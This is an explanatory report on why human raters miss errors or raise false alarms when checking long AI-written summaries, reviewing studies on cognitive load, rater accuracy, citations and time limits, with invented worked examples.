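# Rater overload when checking long model-written summaries: how complexity and time limits cause errors, and how to design the task

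## What checking a long summary asks of a rater

A rater, also called an annotator, assessor or evaluator, judges a language model's output against written instructions. Raters often check whether a model-written summary is faithful to its source, the document or documents it summarizes. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of a factual error from SQuALITY, a collection of science fiction stories with summaries. Under this definition, a statement in a summary is a factual error if it contradicts the source, or if nothing in the source expresses, strongly implies or logically entails it. A true statement can therefore be unfaithful. For example, Krishna and colleagues told some of their raters to reject the statement that apples contain vitamin C when the source, an article about vitamin C, never mentions apples.

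The longer a summary is, the more claims a rater has to check. A claim is one checkable statement, usually a clause or a short sentence. Krishna and colleagues call a summary long if it has at least 150 words, and a summary of that length already contains about a dozen claims. The rater checks them against a source that may be several thousand words long.

The people who check long summaries range from crowdworkers to specialists. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries, published between 2018 and 2022, and found that 73% had no human evaluation of long summaries. Of the 44 that did, 13 used graduate students or researchers, nine used crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (an online market for small paid tasks), two hired freelancers, and 11 gave no details. Recent studies still vary widely in whom they use. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of how well software detects invented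 content in summaries of novels, employed 16 specialists in Chinese language and literature and gave them no strict time limit. *BLooP* (2026) had workers from a crowdsourcing company pick the better of two 50-word summaries of news-length articles, a much lighter task.

Developers use the ratings to compare models. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), raters see a source and six summaries in random order, without knowing which system wrote which. They score each summary on four dimensions, including faithfulness, and then rank all six, so each source requires 24 scores and a ranking. Ratings are also the standard for judging automatic metrics, which are programs that score summaries without a human. A metric is considered good if its scores rise and fall with the raters'. Developers also use some ratings to train models to produce more of what raters approved. Rater errors affect all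 three uses. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue that if raters approve mostly correct summaries that contain a false sentence, an equally lenient metric will appear best, and a model trained on those labels may learn the same leniency.

### Checking one claim

This report uses an invented example from here on. A model has written a 230-word summary of a 5,200-word science fiction story, and both lengths are close to the averages for SQuALITY. The summary contains 20 claims, one of which is false. In the story, a cargo pilot, Mara, lands at a relay station whose beacon has gone dark, and meets its engineer, Dorn, and its commander, Hale. The false claim is claim 14, "He tells her that someone switched the beacon off on purpose." In the story, Mara works this out alone from the station's logbook.

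To check claim 14, the rater first has to find out who "he" and "her" are by going back a sentence or two in the summary, where "he" turns out to be Dorn and not Hale. The rater also has to work out the pronouns in the source. For example, Krishna and colleagues gave their raters a practice claim that a character called Lemuel knocks down another called Retief. The matching passage describes a fist fight largely with pronouns, and only a reader who keeps track of each "he" will see that Retief knocked Lemuel down.

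Next the rater recalls the relevant passage or searches for it. Most of the five raters Krishna and colleagues questioned said they had to read the whole source first, to get the plot and work out who was who. They also used keyword search, which worked well for names and badly for emotions or anything with many synonyms. A search for "beacon" in Mara's story might return thirty hits, and a search for "on purpose" none, because the logbook entry is about a breaker that someone threw by hand. The evidence may also be in two places, with the entry near the beginning and Mara's reading of it near the end. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that finding the evidence was the most time-consuming part of checking. They observed this in their own project, where two graduate students did the rating, and they give no timings for the separate steps.

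After finding a relevant passage, the rater has to remember the claim's details while comparing the two texts, and often has to reread because they have forgotten one. Matching words can mislead the rater. Ding and colleagues give an example in which nearly every word of a false claim matches the source. The source is a fight preview in which Jose Aldo makes the eighth defence of a title against Conor McGregor, but the model's summary describes it as McGregor's eighth defence.

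Raters must then judge whether the source supports each claim, which is sometimes hard to decide. A golf article in the same collection mentions a player's six green jackets, and in the summary the player has won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader can make that inference only by knowing that the jacket is awarded for winning the Masters. Ding and colleagues found that about 9% of model-written sentences needed outside knowledge of this kind. Instructions differ on whether raters may use it. The vitamin C rule above would exclude it, whereas the guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* let raters consult credible references for general knowledge left unexplained in the source. Other sentences are ambiguous. In one summary a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", which is right if 2007 is the year of the protests and unsupported if it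 is the year of the move.

Recording the verdict is easy when the form covers one claim at a time. If the form requires a single score for the whole summary, the rater has to keep a running impression of all 20 claims and turn it into a number at the end.

### Why an unsupported claim costs more

When the source supports a claim, the rater can stop searching once they find the support. Claim 14 has no support, so the rater can rule it out only by looking everywhere the support could be. Raters told Krishna and colleagues that they had to search the source thoroughly before they could confidently mark a claim incorrect.

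In a crude model of the difference, the story is divided into 52 passages of 100 words, and the support for a true claim is equally likely to be in any of them. A rater who reads from the top finds it after (52 + 1)/2 = 26.5 passages on average, but has to read all 52 to check claim 14. Real raters find the support for true claims faster because they remember roughly where things happened and reach the passage in one or two tries, so the real gap is probably much wider than two to one.

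Some false claims take less work to check. The fight scene contradicts the claim about Lemuel, so a rater can reject that claim at once. The logbook scene in Mara's story only makes claim 14 look doubtful, because Dorn might have told Mara the same thing earlier. Some true claims take as much work to check as false ones. A rater would have to search the whole story to confirm the claim "Mara never finds out who did it."

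A rater who stops halfway through the source without finding support for a claim has to guess whether the claim is true. They may accept a false claim or reject a true one whose support appears later in the source.

### Working memory and cognitive load

Working memory holds the small amount of information a person is using at a given moment. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven*, reviewed experiments in which people could repeat back about nine binary digits but only about five one-syllable English words. Miller measured this span in chunks, which are groups of items familiar enough to handle as one. Chunks can become very large with practice. One experimenter drilled himself in renaming groups of binary digits until he could repeat about 40 digits. Miller also warned that the recurrence of the number seven across quite different experiments might be a coincidence.

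Later estimates are lower. Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010) estimates that the central store holds three to five meaningful items in young adults. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people who could not silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks, however long the list was. Researchers still dispute how to define and measure the limit, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* makes clear, but on any of these estimates, twenty claims are more than a rater can hold in mind at once.

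The claims stay on the screen, so the rater needs to keep only the current one in mind. Claim 14 involves about five items, even before the rater starts reading the source: Dorn, Mara, an act of telling, the beacon and a deliberate hand. The rater must also remember which parts of the story are still unsearched. Someone who knows the story well can treat much of this as one chunk.

Miller's review is also relevant to multi-part rating forms. In one experiment, people saw a display for a fraction of a second and then reported on one of its three attributes. They were more accurate if they knew beforehand which attribute to watch. Miller concluded that people can judge several things at once only crudely, and that one way around this limit is to make the judgements one after another. A summary that a rater can reread is very different from a flashed display, so this is at most a reason to suspect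 that scoring four dimensions together makes the scores less accurate.

Cognitive load theory turns such limits into advice for teachers. Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory, and Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, separate two main sources of it. Intrinsic load comes from the material: how many elements a person must relate to each other at the same time, given what that person already knows. A fluent reader takes in the word "characteristics" as one element, while someone still learning to read English sees a row of separate squiggles. Extraneous load comes from the way the material is presented and from what the procedure makes people do. The textbook case is a geometry diagram printed apart from its explanation. Students have to hold bits of one in mind while they hunt through the other, and they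 learn better when the explanation sits inside the diagram. (There is a third term, germane load, for the working memory that goes into learning itself. It has no obvious counterpart in rating.)

The same split applies to summaries. For claim 14, the people, the act, the motive and the two distant passages are intrinsic load, which no screen layout will remove. A source that opens in a separate tab, or a form that scrolls the summary out of sight, adds extraneous load. Raters would probably do better, or at least work faster, with the two texts side by side. The same claim should also be easier for a rater who knows the story or the field, because the limits of working memory apply to new information and largely disappear for familiar information. Krishna and colleagues found that their raters became much faster after the first fifth of a summary. This is only weak support for an effect of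 familiarity, because the time recorded for the early claims may include some of the time raters spent getting to know the source.

The theory is of little use for rating beyond such directions. It is a theory of learning, and its experiments mostly measure how students do on a later test, whereas a rater has to reach the right verdict during the task and doesn't need to remember the story afterwards. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that many of the early experiments did not try to measure load directly and relied on learning results. The theory also does not specify how many claims would overload a rater. It concerns moments when demand exceeds capacity, and a rater with no time limit can avoid most of these by rereading, taking notes and checking one detail at a time, but a time limit leaves much less room to do so.

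We also can't tell from the theory which way an overloaded rater will err. Zhang and colleagues suggest that raters under load fall back on their overall impression and accept a summary that is mostly right. The labels they studied do often look more like an average over sentences than a strict check of each one, but Zhang and colleagues did not vary the load on raters, so overload is only a plausible cause.

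### Counting a rater's errors

A missed error is a false or unsupported claim that the rater accepts. A false alarm is a supported claim that the rater marks as wrong. (Some papers call a missed error a "false positive", because they treat "faithful" as the positive answer.) Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Suppose that one rater checks 100 summaries like the one of Mara's story, 2,000 claims in all, with these invented results:

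| | Rater accepts | Rater marks as wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim has support in the source | 1,843 | 57 (false alarms) | 1,900 |
| Claim is false or unsupported | 40 (missed errors) | 60 | 100 |

This rater catches 60% of the errors, raises a false alarm on 3% of the good claims, and judges 1,903 of the 2,000 claims correctly, for an accuracy of 95.2%. A rater who accepted every claim without reading the story would score 95.0%. When errors are rare, accuracy is a poor measure of whether a rater finds them, so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate should be reported separately.

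Even if a rater rarely misjudges a claim, the chance of at least one mistake also grows with the length of the summary. In most benchmarks, according to Zhang and colleagues, a summary is unfaithful if any part of it lacks support. If a rater judges each claim correctly 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of judging all 20 claims in a summary correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

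Agreement is how often raters give the same verdicts. It differs from accuracy, because two raters who both miss claim 14 still agree about it. Researchers usually correct agreement for chance, commonly with kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Suppose one rater of Mara's story flags only claim 14 and gets every claim right, while another flags only claim 6, which is fine. They agree on 18 of 20 claims, or 90%. But two raters who each flag one claim in 20 at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance, even though the first rater made no mistakes.

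## How often raters get long or complex material wrong

To find out how many errors raters miss, researchers need claims whose correct verdict they already know. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) mixed such claims into a large checking job for specialists, who judged only 60.8% of the known claims correctly. This is low for experts working in their own fields, but the figure is easy to misread.

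### Experts checking research reports

The specialists checked deep research reports, which language models write by searching the web and combining findings from many papers. One report can contain hundreds of checkable claims. The raters were PhD students in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health, and each had published at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the area they checked. Each rater wrote six research questions in that area, and three systems answered them, producing two reports each. The rater then chose the report from each system that they felt more confident about checking. The main test set has 15 reports, which implies about five raters at three reports each.

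Huang and colleagues sampled 40 claims from each report, favouring those that were central to its argument or that an automatic checker flagged as doubtful. Raters marked each sentence as supported, inconclusive or contradictory, and had to check it against the scientific literature as a whole, not just the sources the report cited. A sentence failed if any part of it failed.

A quarter of the items were hidden tests. Huang and colleagues made most of these by altering real sentences from the reports to make them false. In one, they swapped two citations, so each paper was credited with the other's finding. In another, they changed about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they turned a trait that was "among the factors" behind students' listening scores into the primary factor. The other test items were true claims with an explicit citation and a narrow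 scope, such as a single statistic. The raters knew that the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They also reported high confidence in their verdicts.

### What the 60.8% means

The test set contains 143 hidden items, of which 120 were altered and 23 were true. The experts got 87 right. Marking every item as unsupported without reading any would have got 120 right, or 84%. The invented rater in the previous section faced the opposite case, in which errors were rare and accepting everything scored 95%.

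The experts made 56 mistakes. Only 23 items were true, so at most 23 of the mistakes can be false alarms, and at least 33 must be missed errors:

| | Missed errors (of 120 altered claims) | False alarms (of 23 true claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible misses | 33 (28%) | 23 (100%) |
| Most possible misses | 56 (47%) | 0 (0%) |

The first row is very unlikely, because the experts would have had to reject every true claim, and Huang and colleagues had picked the true claims to be easy to confirm. If the experts wrongly rejected three of the 23 true claims, for example, they accepted 53 (44%) of the altered ones. The real miss rate is therefore probably above 40%.

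This calculation assumes that experts could answer either "inconclusive" or "contradictory" for an altered claim and be marked correct. Huang and colleagues merge the two verdicts when they score software, but they do not state whether they do the same for people. If the experts had to choose the right one, some of the 56 mistakes were rejections with the wrong label, and the miss rate was lower. The sample is also small. If the 143 items were independent, the 60.8% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, but the true margin is wider because there were so few raters and reports.

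The experts could recognise most of their errors, so ambiguous test items do not explain the result. About a month after the main work, Huang and colleagues showed the experts the test items and explained how they had made the items, and the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts. Accuracy on the same items also rose to 90.9% after three later rounds in which the experts reviewed verdicts and evidence from models. Working alone, the experts had either missed the evidence or not read it closely enough.

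The reason for these errors is much less clear. The reports were long, the claims were technical, and the raters had to search the web for their own evidence. Nobody checked short reports for comparison, so the study can't separate the effects of length, difficulty and searching. Checking a summary should be easier because the source is fixed, at least if that source is no more technical than these papers. The altered claims also imitated subtle mistakes from real reports, so raters may catch cruder errors more often.

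The closest thing to a direct observation of overload comes from an in-house pilot by Huang and colleagues. They noticed that people concentrated well on the first several claims and did worse as the session went on, and that a specialist in one branch of language model research worked more slowly and made more errors on a report about a neighbouring branch. They give no numbers for either observation, but the pilot led them to redesign the task. They gave raters a sample of the claims instead of all of them, and built a screen from which raters could jump from a claim to its place in the report. Experts had these aids when they achieved the 60.8%.

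### Errors that raters miss in short sources

Raters also miss many errors when the source is short. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three language models summarize each of 32 amateur stories from Reddit. The stories averaged 767 words. The 96 summaries averaged 139 words, slightly below the length that Krishna and colleagues count as long. Three raters from the freelance marketplace Upwork judged every sentence, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence as unfaithful. The raters agreed very well, with a kappa of 0.85, and flagged 35 of the 96 summaries.

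Subbiah and two co-authors then checked these verdicts, which many projects would have treated as the truth, by judging the summaries themselves and discussing each disagreement until they settled it. They found 19 more unfaithful summaries but missed 11 of the 35 that the Upwork raters had flagged. In a third procedure, new raters read a list of possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested. After the researchers had thrown out the bad suggestions, this added six more. In total, 60 of the 96 summaries were unfaithful. The Upwork raters had caught 58% of them and the researchers 72%.

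These percentages are biased because the final count includes every summary that either the Upwork raters or the researchers flagged, so neither group could be counted as raising a false alarm. The count also leaves out any error that nobody found, so both groups may have missed more than the percentages suggest.

The errors that all three procedures caught were mostly about the main events of a story. Errors that at least one procedure missed tended to involve small details or slight twists of meaning. In one story, a man turns down a woman's advances and his husband insults her, but in the summary the first man does both. Only the raters who had GPT-4's suggestions caught this error. Claim 14 in the summary of Mara's story is a similar error, because only how Mara learns the truth is wrong.

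It takes three or four minutes to read a 767-word story, and the Upwork raters had to judge only one sentence at a time. Raters can therefore miss subtle errors even under a fairly light load. But these raters may have been tired or hurried, because each judged all 96 summaries for a flat $100.

The choice of raters made an even larger difference. Before the main work, Subbiah and colleagues asked four people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and four from Upwork to give each summary a single verdict. A group's verdict was "faithful" if at least three of its four members accepted the summary. The Mechanical Turk group accepted 97% of the summaries and the Upwork group 64%. By the final count only 37.5% were faithful, so the Mechanical Turk group missed nearly all the errors. Because both groups had the same texts and question, the length of the material cannot explain the gap, although differences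 in skill, effort or attention could.

### False alarms when raters cannot find the support

The crowdworkers in *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) made the opposite mistake and marked errors that weren't there. They compared short model-written "highlights" of hotels with the hotels' descriptions and marked any words they considered wrong, misleading or missing from the description. In-house experts re-examined 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32.

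This means that about half of the flags were wrong, not that raters flagged half of the good claims. About half of the invented rater's flags were also wrong, even though that rater's false-alarm rate was only 3%. Most claims in a typical summary are good, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many bad flags.

False alarms were more of a problem with longer hotel descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked true claims as errors when they couldn't quickly find the information, even though the instructions encouraged keyword search. This explanation is untested. The short and long descriptions were separate batches about different hotels, and the researchers did not report a false-alarm rate for each batch or track how workers searched.

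Carelessness is another possible explanation. Only 24% of the 124 workers passed both attention checks, one of which was a description of a Dubai hotel with views across the Hudson River. Workers who missed this error were probably not reading the description, however long it was. All workers received base pay regardless of quality, but they received a bonus only if they passed the checks.

### Studies that compare lengths

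Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, looked at whether the length of a model's answer affects how well people spot errors in it. They showed 24 professionals 15 questions from a standard test of critical thinking, each with an answer by GPT-5, and asked whether the answer was correct. Eight answers were. In the other seven the researchers had planted a wrong yes-or-no conclusion after sound reasoning, so a participant could find the error without consulting any source. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and Friedman and colleagues sorted them into three groups by length. Their estimates, converted here into error rates with 95% confidence intervals, were:

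| Length of answer | Accepts a wrong answer (missed error) | Rejects a correct answer (false alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 76% (58–87%) | 29% (15–47%) |
| Medium | 46% (29–64%) | 19% (12–28%) |
| Long | 69% (51–83%) | 21% (7–46%) |

Participants made far more mistakes when the answer was wrong than when it was right, which means they tended to go along with the model. This pattern is fairly solid, but the apparent advantage of medium-length answers is not. Only two or three of the seven wrong answers were of each length, so one unusually easy question could explain the lower miss rate for medium-length answers. The intervals for medium and long answers also overlap. Each question came with an answer of only one length, so the questions differed between lengths too.

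Friedman and colleagues also acknowledge that longer answers take longer to read, so their experiment can't show whether the amount of text, the time spent on it or fatigue made the difference. If load were the main cause, people should also have done best on the short answers, but they missed the most errors in those. Even the longest answer had only 150 words, so we can learn very little from the experiment about long summaries of long sources.

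Longer texts did lead to more mistakes in a simpler task. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, had crowdworkers classify product reviews and the abstracts of scientific papers, for example by whether a study involved people over 60. Workers took only one to five seconds more to decide on the longer documents. The long reviews had at least 1,100 more characters than the short ones, or about 180 words, which most people would need 40 seconds or more to read. The obvious explanation is that workers skimmed, but the researchers calculated decision times from clicks and may have missed some of the reading.

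People also seem to skim when judging whether a document is relevant to a search query. *Hear Me Out* (2023) cites a study in which people spent about 10 seconds on 100-word documents and about 25 seconds on 1,000-word documents. The second figure equals 2,400 words a minute, around ten times a normal reading speed. Other findings in the same review are mixed. In one study, assessors disagreed more about short, easy documents than about long ones, and in another they were more likely to call longer documents relevant. These results apply poorly to summaries because a relevance judge can reasonably stop at the first relevant passage, while a rater who suspects that a claim has no support has to keep reading.

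### Relying on surface cues

Some raters judge a text by features that are easy to see instead of checking what it says. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes this in three evaluators who assessed answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They gave credit for length, formality and the number of references, often ignoring whether the references were relevant. One criticized a clear and complete answer for being "too brief". In the last round, one question was about a UNESCO charter that does not exist. Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed its supposed changes, and none of the evaluators reported the contradiction.

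Oliveira and colleagues believe that the evaluators relied more on such cues as the tasks became denser, but their study design gives little support for this. The number of questions fell from ten to seven to six, and the form changed from scores on a long list of criteria to simpler yes-or-no questions about errors. A copying mistake also spoiled the citations in the first round, so the evaluators' greater attention to references in the second round may have nothing to do with fatigue. Both the evaluators and the two analysts who studied their verdicts said the work was overwhelming, but this doesn't show how the overload affected their judgements. All of them belonged to the research team, and the study describes patterns without giving error rates.

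There is better evidence that citations cause people to trust a text. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted its answers. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the links were taken at random from other people's questions, although random links raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations on just under 10% of the answers that had any.

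*Search Arena* (2025), which analyzed people's preferences between answers from models that search the web, found that people were similarly insensitive to what citations contain. Irrelevant citations were associated with a preference for an answer almost as strongly as supporting ones were, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. These are correlations, and people may have preferred answers with many citations for other reasons.

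The people in both studies were ordinary users, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. A rater told to check each claim should be harder to sway. But the answers in the experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues were at most three sentences long, and the citations still swayed people. People therefore respond to surface cues even without overload, though overload may make raters depend on them more.

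### Inconsistent verdicts

Raters also disagree with each other, which does not always mean that they are working badly. Before any discussion, the three researchers in STORYSUMM all gave the same verdict on only 46% of the summaries. Their kappa was 0.27, against 0.85 for the Upwork raters, yet they ended up finding more of the errors. Part of the difference in agreement is probably due to the task, since the researchers gave one verdict per summary and the Upwork raters gave one per sentence. Krishna and colleagues also found lower agreement on whole-summary ratings than on claim-level ones.

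Evaluators can also notice the same fault and score it differently. In the chatbot study, two evaluators complained that an answer about a train journey had no timetable, but one gave it the lowest score for relevance and the other gave it a middling score. The third evaluator made no comment and gave it the highest score.

Raters do not clearly disagree more on longer material. Schmidtová and colleagues had two workers mark each hotel highlight and measured the overlap between their marked passages on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was low for both lengths, but slightly higher for the longer descriptions (0.34) than for the shorter ones (0.28).

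High agreement does not always mean that raters are right. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues noticed that a second rater from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the ratings more accurate.

### Which failures load explains

To show that overload causes a failure, researchers would have to increase the load while keeping the claims, the raters and the incentives the same. None of the studies above did this for summaries. Each of the four failures certainly happens, but the case for load as the cause differs between them:

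| Failure | Evidence that fits load as a cause | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | Experts missed many altered claims in long reports; crowdworkers made more mistakes on longer texts | Raters miss subtle errors in short stories too; the comparisons of length used different texts |
| False alarms | Crowdworkers raised more with longer hotel descriptions | Most of those workers failed the attention checks; nobody observed their searches |
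| Inconsistency | Agreement is lower when one verdict covers a whole summary | Disagreement was no worse with longer hotel descriptions; raters also apply different standards |
| Reliance on surface cues | Evaluators who felt overwhelmed favoured long answers with many references | Citations raise trust even in answers of three sentences |

The case that overload causes rater mistakes is strongest for missed errors. The mechanism is plausible, the observed drop in attention supports it, and the crowdworkers' short decision times suggest that they skipped text. But the results for short stories mean that a lighter load would still leave many misses, since a rater with a short source and plenty of time can overlook a wrong pronoun.

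It is a reasonable guess that workers raised false alarms because they gave up searching, but many in that group were not paying attention. Inconsistency seems to depend at least as much on the form and the raters' standards as on length. The evidence on surface cues is the least informative about load, because the only experiment that assigned the cue at random used only short answers.

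## What time limits do to accuracy

A rater with less time stops searching sooner, so they decide on less evidence. They may also skim the source, check only some of the claims, or trust the summary wherever it reads well. People who answer faster usually answer less accurately, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) lists two common explanations, that people in a hurry search for less information and that they use it less systematically. It adds that they may switch to rules of thumb based on the most informative cues, which can work well if such cues exist, but claim 14 has none. A rater with a minute to check it might search the story for "beacon", read the first few of thirty hits, see nothing that contradicts the claim, and accept it.

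A time limit can change two different things about a rater. Sensitivity is how well they tell bad claims from good ones, and response bias is how ready they are to flag anything at all. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions, measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of bad claims that the rater flags, F is the share of good claims that they flag, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A rater who flags 50% of bad claims and 16% of good ones has a d′ of about 0 − (−1) = 1. Suppose this rater becomes readier to flag, and now catches 69% of the bad claims but also flags 31% of the good ones. Their d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5), which is still 1. They miss fewer errors without having become any better at recognising them.

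### Experiments in which less time did harm

Sultan and colleagues had 760 Americans judge 32 news headlines each, half of them true. One group could take as long as they liked, and the other had six seconds per headline. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it. The limit lowered sensitivity, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but both groups were about equally biased towards calling headlines false. The loss in accuracy was small, but so was the time pressure, since people in a pilot without a limit had taken a median of 6.9 seconds.

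Sultan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Bago and colleagues, in which people judged headlines within seven seconds while doing a second mental task, then reconsidered without the time limit or the second task. The revised answers were more accurate, mainly because people believed fewer of the false headlines.

In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) tested time limits outside the laboratory. For two weeks, 110 students received three fresh news items a day on their phones, each a headline with up to three sentences of text. Some items were genuine, some were paraphrased by GPT-4, and the rest contained false information that GPT-4 had inserted. The students rated how likely each item was to be accurate, from 1 to 5. On randomly chosen occasions, the item disappeared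 after seven seconds, but the students had unlimited time to answer.

Students rated true items 1.09 points higher than false ones without the limit, but only 0.82 points higher with it. Most of the change came from the false items, which students rated 0.22 points higher under the limit. Their ratings of true items did not change significantly. Students without the limit could also reread the item as they answered, because it stayed on screen next to the questions, while students under the limit had to rely on memory. Some of the harm may therefore come from forgetting, which would matter less for a rater who can still see the summary.

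Pace can also matter when there is no deadline. In *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, Flores Cruz (2026) varied how fast the words of AI-generated passages appeared. Readers at 100 words a minute noticed more inconsistencies than readers at 600, which is more than twice a normal reading speed. However, readers at the slower speed were also more willing to flag errors, and sensitivity did not differ between the speeds. The worked example above shows the same pattern, where more hits come with more false alarms. Slowing the text therefore seems useful if missed errors are the main worry.

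A fourth result, from Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, is much weaker evidence. They collected 2,438 judgements of news fragments from 504 people and split the judgements at the median time of 34 seconds. People were right about whether the news was real or fake in 67.3% of the faster judgements and 74.1% of the slower ones. Nobody assigned the times, so the slower judgements may have come from more careful people or from easier fragments. Loth and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, partly because they did not account for each person making several judgements.

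In all three randomized experiments, people with less time missed more false material. The results for false alarms differed. In Sultan and colleagues' experiment, hurried people also rejected more true headlines. In Shevchenko and colleagues', they did not rate true items significantly lower, and Flores Cruz's fast readers flagged less of everything. If these results carry over to summaries, a tight limit will probably increase missed errors, but its effect on false alarms is hard to predict. Applying them to summaries is a large extrapolation, though, because most participants were judging whether a few sentences of news sounded true, with no source to search.

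### The case for a limit

The best evidence for time limits comes from relevance judging, in which people decide whether a document answers a search query. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, found that crowdworkers judged best with 25 to 30 seconds per document, and better than workers with no limit. If that were true of summaries, a developer could get better ratings for less money.

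Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, reports all four experiments. It gives a sensible reason to expect time limits to help, which is that too much time may encourage distraction or attract lazy workers. When there was no limit, the judgements that agreed best with earlier, more expert ones took roughly 5 to 25 seconds, and very slow judgements were worse. Loth and colleagues saw the reverse, and both findings are observational. Limits of three and seven seconds were mostly too short.

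Maddalena then compared several kinds of limit. The figures below are kappas between the crowd's combined verdicts and the verdicts of six master's students in information studies, on a four-level scale of relevance:

| Time per document | Workers in the US | Workers in India |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| At most 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| At most 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Exactly 25 seconds | 0.54 | 0.53 |
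| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

A time limit made almost no difference when workers could answer early, and the gain appeared only when they had to wait until the time ran out. With no limit, half of the judgements by US workers had taken 13 seconds or less, and three quarters had taken about 27 seconds or less, so "exactly 30 seconds" gave most workers more time with the document than they would have chosen. The result therefore supports a minimum time at least as much as a maximum.

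The location of the peak is also somewhat uncertain. Maddalena tried ten fixed times and reports the advantage of 25 to 30 seconds as statistically significant, but the kappas for US workers rise and fall, with 0.54 at 6 seconds, 0.46 at 10, 0.60 at 21.5 and 0.54 at 25. The number of workers per document also varied, from 25 at 6 seconds to three at 50, because the experiment held total paid time constant. When Maddalena used three workers throughout, quality rose until about 30 seconds and then roughly levelled off. So longer viewing in itself did little or no harm, but mainly used up money that could have paid for more workers.

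### Limits crossed with shorter texts

Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment at the University of Waterloo. In a laboratory, 48 people, almost all of them students, each judged 120 newspaper articles in six sets of 20. The sets combined three limits (15, 30 or 60 seconds) with two lengths of text: the full article, or one paragraph that software had picked out as the most relevant. Half of the articles were relevant to the topic. The results, averaged over both lengths, were:

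| Limit | Average time used | Accuracy | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| 30 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 70% | 64% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 17.0 seconds | 72% | 64% | 23% |

Tighter limits barely reduced accuracy, and the differences in that column are not statistically significant. But the effect in the last column is highly significant. Under the tightest limit, people wrongly accepted 30% of irrelevant articles instead of 23%. Accuracy barely changed because they also accepted slightly more of the relevant ones. (Rahbariasl says people became more liberal with more time, but by these figures they became stricter, accepting fewer articles of both kinds.) Someone who tested a time limit on summaries and looked only at accuracy could overlook a rise in missed errors.

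Every condition in the experiment had a time limit, but the 60-second limit was close to having none. People overran it on about 4% of the full articles and none of the excerpts, whereas they overran the 15-second limit on about 21% of the full articles.

Shorter texts saved time without lowering accuracy. People took 10.6 seconds on average for an excerpt and 14.9 for a full article, and were right 72% and 70% of the time, respectively. But they still wrongly accepted more irrelevant excerpts when the time limit was shorter, 31% with 15 seconds compared with 24% with 60 seconds. They took less than nine seconds on average under the 15-second limit, so a countdown may push people to accept texts hastily even when they have time left.

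### Why an exhaustive check is different

A relevance judge can stop at the first matching passage, so extra time soon adds little, and a time limit mostly removes time in which attention might wander. But a rater checking one of many claims in a long summary has no such stopping point.

Suppose, as in the crude model of Mara's story, that the support for a true claim is equally likely to be anywhere in the story, and that the rater has time to search only half of the story for each of the 20 claims. On average, they confirm 9.5 of the 19 true claims. The other 9.5 remain unresolved, as does claim 14, which is false, and the rater has seen nothing that distinguishes it from the others. If they accept all the unresolved claims, they get 19 of 20 verdicts right but miss the only error. If they reject them all, they catch the error but raise an average of 9.5 false alarms.

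A rater who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore accept. This changes only when the expected number of unresolved true claims falls below one. If f is the share of the story that the rater has searched, the condition is

19 × (1 − f) < 1

or f > 18/19, which is about 95%. Until the rater has searched almost the whole story, a failure to find support more likely means that they haven't reached it yet than that the claim is false. Raters with a good memory of the story search far more efficiently than this, so the 95% should not be taken literally. But the model gives a reason why a limit would produce missed errors in particular, without any carelessness on the rater's part.

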